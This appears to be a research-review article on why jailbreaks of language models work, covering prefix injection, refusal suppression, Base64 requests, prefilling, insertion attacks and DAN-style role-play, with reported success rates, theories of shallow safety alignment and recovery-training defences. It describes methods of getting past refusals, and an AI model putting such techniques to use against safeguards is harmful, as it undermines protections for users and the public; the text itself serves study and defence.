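# Prefilling, many-shot and role-play jailbreaks: why one cause does not explain them

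## What are the two usual explanations for a failed refusal?

A jailbreak is an input, or some other intervention, that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. These requests are usually for help with something harmful, such as a crime or a weapon. ChatGPT users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022, and jailbreaks have continued to work through several generations of models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that, for every system its testers had tried to break, they had found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request.

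The best-defended systems have become much harder to break, but the rest are far behind. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. It found no jailbreak that worked on most of the harmful requests in a domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

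When a model answers a request it has learned to refuse, most researchers still use one of two explanations that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023). Either the model's training goals conflict, or its safety training never covered that kind of input. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026), a paper on defences, sorts jailbreaks into two types on this basis. Both explanations depend on how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

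### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

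Several jailbreaks depend on the fact that a model predicts each new word from its own previous words as well as the user's.

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) until it is good at predicting a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then continued with senators, executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named the president, gave his dates in office and stopped.

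The later stages begin with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model, still by next-token prediction, to produce the assistant's side of example conversations. In preference training, which comes next, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Lambert stresses that instruction tuning works token by token on answers the model should imitate, while preference training judges whole answers and also shows the model which ones to avoid.

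In safety training, developers write harmful requests paired with refusals for the model to imitate, and they collect comparisons that rank the refusal above the harmful answer. This makes refusals likely after certain inputs, just as training does for any other answer, without adding a separate mechanism for refusing.

One technical detail matters for everything that follows. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit flaws in the reward model, and a model that drifts too far can end up writing nonsense. Developers therefore usually tie it to its starting point:

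training reward = reward-model score − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. For InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, OpenAI added another term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. Training on this objective teaches a model to refuse while also rewarding it for continuing to predict text well.

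Too much refusal also makes a model less useful, so developers cannot simply maximize it. Lambert recalls that chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, because the word resembled a threat. He attributes this more to choices about data and deployment than to the training method.

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under the attack. Researchers compute it in different ways. Wei and colleagues read every response themselves and counted those that were harmful and on topic, even if the information was inaccurate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used another model to judge the responses and counted only requests that the target model had refused before the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026),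 in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates compare unlike things and so do not support the conclusions drawn from them. Comparisons are safest within a single study that uses the same requests and the same model and changes only one thing.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a single set of weights to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. For most prompts, these aims don't conflict. Wei and colleagues call it "competing objectives" when a prompt makes safety conflict with text prediction or instruction following. The model must then either give the forbidden answer or produce something that the rest of its training has made very unlikely.

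Their main example is prefix injection. The prompt tells the model to begin its answer with specific words that would normally open a willing reply, and then makes the harmful request. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, and an instruction about opening words looks harmless, so the model writes them. It then has to continue from those words, and in its training text a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening.

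Instruction following plays a larger part in refusal suppression. The prompt sets style rules that exclude the words models normally use to refuse, including apologies. Following these rules makes the usual first words of a refusal less likely, so the model is more likely to start its answer some other way. Once it has started, it is far more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

To test these explanations, the researchers compared each attack with a slightly altered version. They used 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data (records of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The altered version of prefix injection asked the model to open with a neutral greeting. The altered version of refusal suppression reversed the rules, so that they encouraged apologies and disclaimers. The table gives the share of the 32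 requests that each model answered.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Same, with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Same, with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% |

The results on GPT-4 match the explanation's prediction. Telling the model to open with certain words does little unless those words are ones that would not come before a refusal. A list of style rules has no effect by itself. So the unusual layout of these prompts cannot fully explain why they worked.

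However, there were only 32 requests, so 22% against 6% means seven answers against two. Fisher's exact test, treating the two runs as independent samples, gives a p-value of about 0.15, so chance could plausibly have produced the gap. Eight answers against none is much stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.005. The control in that comparison used rules that encourage apologies, which may push the model towards refusing. But the plain request is also a fair baseline, and GPT-4 answered only 3% of those.

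Prefix injection failed completely on Claude v1.3, while refusal suppression got some answers. Perhaps Anthropic had weighted safety more heavily against instruction following, or perhaps its safety data already contained prompts that dictate how a response opens. The failure of prefix injection is consistent with both possibilities, which correspond to the two usual explanations.

The argument from the GPT-4 controls has a similar gap. The controls show that the content of the opening matters, but not that safety training had covered answers with such an opening. The training may well have contained very few answers that start to comply and then refuse. Researchers later studied this possibility under the name shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

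### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining uses a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model gains many abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues define mismatched generalization as a failure on inputs that are outside the safety training data but within the scope of pretraining. The model can interpret the request and follow instructions in that form, but it hasn't learned to refuse requests written that way.

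Encoded text is the clearest case. Base64 is a standard scheme for writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4's pretraining data contained enough Base64 for the model to follow instructions written in it, but its safety training data probably contained none. GPT-4 answered some requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their safety data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm the two explanations only indirectly. Part of their evidence is that new attacks they designed using the explanations worked. This suggests that the explanations are useful for finding weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about why any particular attack works, because an attack designed to create a conflict may also fall outside the safety data.

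Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, define the two explanations by what the training data cover. Competing objectives arise where helpful answers overlap with harmful ones, so training both encourages and discourages the same answer. Mismatched generalization arises where pretraining data cover an input but preference data do not. They add another weakness, lack of robustness, for cases where the safety data contain some examples but too few. It is debatable whether this is a separate cause or whether it shows that coverage, the extent to which safety data include inputs and partial answers of a given kind, is a matter of degree.

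### What each explanation predicts

The distinction matters because the two explanations call for different repairs. If the cause is conflict, the model has learned that it should refuse the request, but something stronger overrides the refusal. Developers then have to change the balance, either by giving safety more weight relative to instruction following or by letting training move the model farther away from its pretrained version. Wei and colleagues suggest going further and including human values in pretraining, so that safety isn't only added afterward.

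If a refusal fails because safety training didn't cover that kind of input, the balance between safety and other training objectives may be fine wherever the safety training applies. The fix is to add examples of the missing kinds of input to the safety data, each paired with a refusal. Putting more weight on safety should do little for an input on which the model has never learned to refuse.

Both repairs have limits. Too much weight on safety makes the model refuse to discuss Linux processes again, and nobody can list every kind of input in advance. The repairs also overlap, because a developer who adds thousands of refusals to the training data both widens its coverage and shifts the balance toward safety. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (July 2026) reports both problems in one experiment. Safety tuning on some kinds of unfinished prompt did not protect a model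 against most other kinds, and the abrupt refusals it taught conflicted with the model's tendency to continue a text coherently.

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that making models larger would not by itself remove either cause. Conflict comes from the training objective. As long as that objective rewards staying close to the pretrained model, as InstructGPT's did, this goal can compete with safety at any model size. For coverage, they argued that scale could make the problem worse, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model in their study, was safe from Base64 requests mainly because it could not read them. As a remedy, they proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

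Later work mostly supports the argument, but suggests that size increases the effect of safety training. Howe and colleagues attacked models across a wide range of sizes and found that size did not reliably help models without safety training. On a spam-detection task, one model with more than 50 times the parameters of another was easier to fool. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, which had been through safety training, the larger ones were steadily harder to jailbreak. This is probably because larger models learned more from each example in adversarial training, where developers train a model on attacks against it.

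*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that, among small models, two attacks written in meaningful language succeeded more often on the larger ones (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50). Its explanation is similar to the 2023 argument about Base64, that a more capable model understands the attack better. AISI compared frontier models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and that the effort a company put into its defences mattered most.

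The two models that resisted FAR.AI's attacks do not contradict any of this. Safeguards at that level include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that check the model's reasoning. The filters and monitors can stop a jailbreak even if the model would have complied, so the system's success is weak evidence that the conflict or the gap in coverage is gone.

### When both causes contribute

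A prompt can both create a conflict and fall outside the safety data, although most classifications treat the two explanations as alternatives, as this section has so far. The table below uses invented numbers to show what this could look like. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the same set of harmful requests.

| | Safety data cover the input | Safety data do not cover the input |
|---|---|---|
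| No conflict between objectives | 2% | 15% |
| Conflict between objectives | 10% | 60% |

Suppose an attack is in the bottom right cell, with a 60% success rate. Removing the conflict alone would cut that rate to 15%, and extending the coverage alone would cut it to 10%. Both are large reductions, but neither reaches 2%. This failure has a mixed cause, meaning that the conflict and the gap in coverage both contribute to it, and removing either would reduce it. If both cells in the bottom row were 60%, coverage would make no difference to the attack, and conflict alone would explain its success.

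The invented numbers also show why it can be a mistake to ask what percentage of a failure each cause accounts for. Removing the conflict lowers the attack's success rate by 45 points, and extending the coverage lowers it by 50. Those reductions total 95 points, but the attack's success rate is only 58 points above the 2% floor. The causes amplify each other in this example, so their separate effects do not add up to the whole. If the effects simply added, the bottom right cell would be 23% instead of 60%.

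A failure has a mixed cause when both explanations apply to it, which can happen even if the prompt uses a single technique. This is different from what Peláez-González and colleagues call "mixed attacks", which are prompts that combine techniques from more than one of their categories, such as an encoded request with a dictated opening. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), on newer attacks that present harmful requests as verse or stories, assigns each form mainly to one explanation but concedes that both mechanisms probably operate at once.

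Three well-known attacks are good candidates for a mixed cause, because each pushes the model towards compliance and may also put it in a situation that its safety data lack. Prefilling fixes the first tokens of the model's answer, so the model continues from an opening it did not write. This differs from prefix injection, which asks the model to begin with certain words that it can still decline to write. Many-shot jailbreaking places a long series of example exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before the real request. A role-play jailbreak asks the model to answer as a character who supposedly has no restrictions, as in the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts that spread soon after ChatGPT's release.

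## Why does a forced opening lead a model to answer what it would refuse?

Prefilling is the easiest of the three attacks to analyse because the attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and supplies only the start of the model's answer. Many models that would otherwise refuse the request then answer it.

### What prefilling changes

Normally, a model draws the first token of its answer from P(y | x), where x is the request. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define prefilling as fixing the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ. The model's first draw then comes from a different distribution:

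without prefilling: y₁ ~ P(y | x)

with prefilling: yₖ₊₁ ~ P(y | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

A model has the same weights whether or not its opening is forced. It receives a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence shows that somebody else wrote the start of the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can force an opening. Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers this way from every open-weight model they attacked, often for more than 95% of requests.

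In prefix injection, by contrast, the model has to write the opening itself. If x′ is the request plus the instruction to begin with the opening s, then

P(s, then a harmful answer | x′) = P(s | x′) × P(harmful answer | x′, s)

The first factor measures whether the model obeys the instruction to begin with the given opening, and the second measures whether it continues from there. Claude v1.3 answered none of Wei and colleagues' requests under prefix injection, and either factor could have been close to zero. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 and removes that instruction from the prompt. The harmful request is still an instruction, but it was also in the prompt when the model refused, so it cannot explain why the model now answers.

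This makes prefilling a cleaner test of the pull to continue a text, although a gap in coverage could still contribute to its success.

### Safety training that fades after a few tokens

How far into an answer does safety training reach? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this by comparing chat models with the base models that developers had trained them from. Their measure was the KL divergence, which also appears as the penalty in the training reward. For two distributions P and Q over the next token, it is

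KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

with the sum running over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when P gives high probability to tokens that Q makes unlikely. Suppose a chat model gives 98% of its probability to words that open a refusal, and the base model gives those words 10%. Treating all other words as one group, the divergence is about 2.16 (with natural logarithms). If the two models instead give refusal words 6% and 5%, it is about 0.001.

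Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. They then fed these answers to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. At each position, they computed the divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat models predicted the next token much as the base models did.

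Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 later. They also counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. On harmful requests the count fell from 45 at early positions to 35 at later ones, but on harmless requests it also fell, from 30 to 25. Some of the decline in divergence therefore probably has nothing to do with safety. Any two competent models may agree more as the text so far narrows down what can come next.

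Low divergence between the chat model and its base model late in a harmful answer is still a safety problem, whatever causes it. The base model has little tendency to stop and refuse, so a chat model that closely matches it at that point has little tendency to do so either.

Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. They give an extreme case to show how a model can look safe while having it. Let h be a harmful answer, h₁ its first token and h₂… the rest. Then

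P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂… | x, h₁)

If training reduces the first factor to 0 but leaves the second at 1, the model never produces h on its own, yet it still completes h whenever someone supplies h₁.

### A refusal opening makes a base model look safe

Safety training can work while changing so little because pretraining has already taught the model how refusals continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to HEx-PHI with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues began the base models' answers with phrases of this kind, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge how many of the results were harmful.

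| Opening written for the model | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These base models had no safety training, yet an opening refusal of about six words made them almost as safe as the chat versions, which scored 0% and 2.1% without any prefilling. In ordinary text, people who open with a refusal rarely go on to help. A developer can therefore get most of the visible benefit of safety training by making the model likely to open with a refusal, since the base model already tends to continue one.

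The same experiment shows that the tendency to continue isn't harmful in itself, because it also leads the model to continue a refusal when the response opens with one.

Qi and colleagues reversed the experiment to attack the chat models, prefilling the first tokens of each harmful answer. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they prefilled more tokens. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty.

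Most of the increase comes from the first five tokens, as shallow safety alignment would predict. The curve then flattens, and even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, the model did not produce a harmful continuation in 43% of cases. Some of those continuations may have been refusals, and others may have been too vague for GPT-4 to classify as harmful.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, but *ShallowDefend*, an October 2026 paper on defending models in long conversations, still treats shallow alignment as the normal condition of current models. In the 2025 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues caution that shallow alignment does not account for every vulnerability.

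### Why training leaves the gap

Ordinary safety training gives a model very little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer, and Qi and colleagues offer a reason for each stage. In instruction tuning, nobody naturally writes an example answer that begins to explain a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once it refuses at the first word nearly every time, it almost never produces the opening of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises what would follow.

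Part of the cause is a gap in the safety training data. The data may include a harmful request thousands of times but never show that request followed by the start of a willing answer, which is what prefilling creates.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a mathematical argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. In training, the gradient tells the developer's program which way to change the weights, and by how much. Young proves that position t adds the following to the gradient of expected harm:

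average, over the openings the model writes, of Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

The covariance term measures whether the choice of token t changes how harmful the answer will be. The first token usually does change this, because a refusal word leads to a harmless answer and a willing word may not. If the first k tokens fully determine the answer's harmfulness, every position after k adds exactly zero. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon.

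The formula also reflects Qi and colleagues' point. It averages over openings that the model itself writes, so an opening it almost never writes has almost no effect on the average, even if a later refusal would make the answer much less harmful.

The two explanations are less independent than they look, because the conflict between continuing and refusing helps produce the gap in coverage. The first few tokens settle how harmful an answer will be only if the model rarely turns back after them. A strong pull to continue therefore shortens the harm horizon. When the horizon is short, training does not teach the model to turn back, so the model remains unlikely to do so.

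Young concludes that standard training objectives cannot produce deep safety alignment, however well developers optimise them. This conclusion holds within his model of training, in which harm is a known function of the text and each prompt is considered separately. He also points out that the theorem describes which positions in an answer training acts on directly, not where behaviour changes. All positions share the same weights, so a change that improves the first token can alter the fiftieth as a side effect.

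Divergence alone is therefore a poor test of depth. Young predicts that a chat model can differ from its base model late in an answer and still be no more likely to return to a refusal. *SAVeR²* (November 2026), on safety training for models that reason before they answer, reports divergence that stays high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on general ones. By Young's argument, showing depth would also require measuring how often the model refuses after a harmful opening.

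### How confident predictions weaken the training signal

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. They argue that a model's tendency to continue in line with the text so far makes safety training shallow, even though the model trains on every word of each refusal.

Autoregressive consistency is the tendency of a next-token predictor to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Formally, a base model has it on a set of texts if, for every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

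P_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε for every t > t_c

Lyu and colleagues assume that once the model has seen enough of a refusal from the safety data, or enough of a harmful answer, it is nearly certain of every token that follows.

Their argument depends on how models learn from prediction errors. A model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, training minimises −log p, which pushes that token's score up with strength 1 − p. The push is 0.95 when the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 when it gives a later word a probability of 0.99.

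Lyu and colleagues quantify this with a bound. Under their assumption, the squared derivatives of the late probabilities with respect to the scores sum to less than 2ε. If C is the upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights, each late token contributes a gradient smaller than C√(2ε) / (1 − ε). For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14C.

The main theorem extends this from one training step to many. Each step barely changes the late predictions, so they remain confident and the next step barely changes them either. By the end of training, the late predictions are still within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The result covers both instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferences between pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

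In the second case, the pairs include harmful answers, marked as the ones to avoid, so the training data do cover text from deep inside harmful answers. Under the theorem's assumptions, the model still learns little from this text because it already assigned high probability to how each harmful answer continues. The pairs also only make the harmful words less likely, and they contain no examples of a refusal that starts partway through a harmful answer.

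### How much the theorem explains

Besides near-certain late predictions, the theorem assumes limits on the size of the gradients and on how sharply the model's outputs can respond to its weights. It also assumes a small learning rate, which must be smaller for runs with more steps. Together these conditions restrict how far training can move the model, so the conclusion that late predictions barely change comes partly from assuming fairly gentle training. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds on the first few tokens.

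The assumption about certainty is the hardest to defend. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each next token in these responses. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions for both refusals and harmful answers, then levelled off at around 0.5.

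They accept that this supports only a weaker version of the assumption. An exact-token probability of 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many words could come next. The sharp rise is also good evidence that the models pick up a direction and keep to it.

A probability of 0.5 on the correct token is much weaker evidence for the shallow-training explanation. With p = 0.5, ε is also 0.5, and the bound on the squared derivatives becomes 1. Softmax's squared derivatives never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. The push on the correct token's score averages 0.5, and the largest possible push is 1. At this level of confidence, the push per token could be at most about twice as strong early in a refusal as late in it, and a refusal has far more late tokens than early ones.

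So the gradients can explain the steep fall in divergence only if something else contributes. One possibility is that nearly all refusals begin the same way and then vary. Gradient updates for the opening words would then add up across thousands of examples, while those for later words would partly cancel. The theorem does not cover this possibility.

Qi and colleagues found support for the general idea by undoing the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained it on 100 harmful answers and recorded the prediction error and the gradient at each token position. Both were much larger over the first few tokens. The chat model could already predict the later words of those answers fairly well, so it had relatively little to learn about them. Six training steps raised the share of its answers that were harmful from 1.5% to 87.9%.

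### A harmful passage inside a refusal

If a model simply continues in whatever direction the text has taken, the start of the answer should matter no more than any other part. Lyu and colleagues tested this with a "random insertion attack". They took a complete refusal, cut it off at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Prefilling is the special case in which the cut comes before the first word.

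The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. Longer harmful passages generally worked better, but even ten tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that wandered off the subject or objected in unusual words would count as having complied. The choice of test makes a large difference on this model. In Bach and colleagues' study, human graders found that prefilling worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat for only 23.0% of requests, compared with 57.0% after forty tokens in a study that used GPT-4 as the judge, though the two studies also used different requests and openings. The 75% figure therefore probably overstates how often the model gave real help.

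Comparing the two attacks under the same test is more reliable. Lyu and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals and then tried both attacks on it. With 25 harmful tokens, insertion succeeded 76.6% of the time and prefilling 75.3%. With 100 tokens, the rates were 85.8% and 84.3%. The model got no measurable protection from having already begun to refuse, and the extra training evidently hadn't taught it to recover either.

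Safety training still alters the first few tokens most, but those tokens don't determine the rest of the answer, because a few recent words can outweigh a much longer refusal before them. A defence that protected only the opening would leave every later position vulnerable.

The insertion result does not distinguish conflict from coverage any better than prefilling does. Safety data are also unlikely to contain a refusal that suddenly turns into instructions, because hardly anyone would write one. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to autoregressive consistency, but a lack of training in recovering from such a text would produce the same result.

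### A rival account of the gradients

Bach and colleagues also trace shallow alignment to weak gradients at late positions, but they give two reasons other than confidence. First, a late token depends on more text, so its training signal passes through more complicated computations and becomes diluted. Second, early tokens, unlike the last ones, form part of the context for later predictions, so errors in those predictions also help train what the model does early on.

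The second reason is plausible. The first is harder to accept because transformers, the type of network behind these models, compute every position's prediction through the same number of layers. Base models also learn to predict the later parts of long documents well with the same kind of loss, which they would struggle to do if position alone badly weakened the signal.

The two accounts also differ on what would happen if refusals began late in the training examples. On Lyu and colleagues' account, the model would learn readily from such examples, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is surprising, and surprising tokens produce large gradients. A general weakening with position would make these examples much less useful. Qi and colleagues found that models do learn from them, which favours Lyu and colleagues' account.

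In their most informative experiment, which does not depend on their theory of gradients, Bach and colleagues compared the token scores of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B at each step of the answer. They lowered the score of any token that the base model scored higher than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerates whatever safety training has changed, without further training. The success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

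So safety training had some effect at later positions. The chat model's predictions there had shifted away from the harmful answer compared with the base model's, but not by enough to change the outcome.

### Evidence of two opposing pulls

If continuing and refusing compete during a prefilled answer, researchers should be able to find both inside the model and strengthen one against the other. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared asking for an opening with supplying one by changing only the position of a phrase that invites a willing answer. The models usually refused when the phrase stood at the end of the user's message. They complied far more often when it came just after the marker that closes the user's message, where the answer begins.

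Deng and colleagues then looked for which parts of the model were responsible. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a model the size of Llama-2-7B-Chat has about a thousand heads. They copied the activity of individual heads from one version of the prompt to the other and found that only a small number had much effect on the output. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, most of those heads were in the middle and later layers.

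Next they switched off the important heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack then worked more often, and a continuation head if it worked less often. Finally, they multiplied the output of three heads of each kind by five. The table shows the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Unchanged model | Safety heads × 5 | Continuation heads × 5 |
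|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Adjusting three heads of either kind was enough to change the result substantially, with the same prompts and weights. This is the most direct evidence of a conflict, because it comes from changing the balance inside the model rather than rewording the request.

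However, the test does not fully support the label "continuation head". Deng and colleagues picked out these heads by their effect on jailbreaks, so the heads might specifically help a model comply with requests, rather than continue text in general. The answers were also only 32 tokens long, too short to show whether a model would have complied and then stopped.

Even so, the safety heads still had some effect after the forced opening. If the model had learned nothing that applied in that position, amplifying them should not have helped. What it had learned was too weak to overcome its tendency to continue the opening. More training on such openings might strengthen that learning, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that weakening the tendency to continue would also help.

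## Can training on interrupted harmful answers stop prefilling?

If prefilling works only because safety data never include a half-written harmful answer, then adding such answers, each followed by a refusal, should stop the attack and its close variants. If the model's tendency to continue a text is also part of the cause, some attacks should still work after this training, and weakening that tendency should help even without the new data. Most of the researchers who developed these remedies wanted to make models safer, not to test these predictions, but their results can be used to test them.

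### Refusals that start mid-answer

Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The model learns to produce only the refusal, so training increases

log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

The refusal begins wherever the harmful text stops, often in the middle of a sentence, so the result isn't coherent English.

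They continued training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples. Half the time they set k to zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they picked k at random between 1 and 100. To stop the model from refusing everything, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers, weighted four times as heavily as the safety examples.

Training on this small dataset cut the attack's success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The model lost little general ability, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

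The training also helped against attacks that don't write any of the model's answer. GCG is an automated search for a string that, when added to a request, makes an agreeable opening likely. Its success rate on HEx-PHI dropped from 36.5% to 18.4%. Another attack samples answers under many settings until one gets past the refusal, and its success rate dropped from 54.9% to 11.3%. Both attacks work by getting the model past its first few words, so a model that can still refuse later should resist them better. But GCG's success rate fell by only about half, while prefilling's fell by more than nine-tenths, so GCG's strings may do more than change the opening.

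The prefills in this test were at most forty tokens long, well within the range of lengths in the training examples. Qi and colleagues also compared the retrained model only with the original, so some of the gain could have come from training on extra refusals, regardless of where in the answer they started.

### The same refusals from different starting points

Lyu and colleagues ran the missing control by further training three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data, with the same weight on safety relative to harmless instructions. The first copy learned to refuse directly after the request. The second learned to refuse after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer, much as in Qi and colleagues' method. The third learned to refuse after a 50-token harmful passage that interrupted a refusal. For each of the third copy's examples, they tried 32 random positions for the passage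 and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text relative to starting a new refusal.

They then attacked each copy with prefilling and with insertion, which places the harmful passage partway through a refusal. The table gives the attack success rates for harmful passages of 50 and 100 tokens.

| Where the refusals began in training | Prefilling, 50 | Insertion, 50 | Prefilling, 100 | Insertion, 100 |
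|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after the request | 80.4% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| After a harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| After a harmful passage inside a refusal | 11.0% | 3.4% | 21.2% | 5.9% |

Adding more ordinary refusals to training did not help, and both attacks still succeeded 80.4% of the time. The rate was 9.0% for the copy of the model trained to refuse after a harmful opening. The two copies had the same data and the same weight on safety, so the difference comes from where the refusals began. This is the clearest evidence that a gap in training coverage contributes to prefilling's success.

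The training helped against insertion, but less than it helped against prefilling. Insertion would have stayed near 80% if the second copy had learned only to handle a harmful opening, and it should have fallen to about 9% if the copy had learned to stop harmful text wherever it appears. It fell to 22.3%, a drop about four-fifths as large as the one for prefilling.

In the other direction, training on insertions protected against prefilling almost as well as training on prefilling itself. The copy trained on insertions scored 11.0% on prefilling, which is within the run-to-run variation of the copy trained on that attack, even though its training passages came after some refusal text rather than at the very start of the answer. Training on varied positions apparently taught the model something more general than training on one fixed position did. Selecting the hardest positions may also have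 helped, since the other copy's training didn't include that step.

Two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, gave similar results. After they were trained on harmful openings, 50-token insertions still succeeded 23.7% of the time on Llama and 17.0% on Gemma. Insertion training lowered these rates to 2.5% and 2.1%.

The reason some attacks still succeeded is less clear. For all three models, the copy trained on 50-token openings resisted 25-token openings better than 50-token ones, although it had never trained on the shorter length. On Llama 2, the attack success rates were 3.8% and 9.0%. This could be because a model is more likely to continue a harmful answer when more of it is already written. But the training included both immediate refusals and refusals after 50 tokens, so it may also have prepared the model better for lengths in between.

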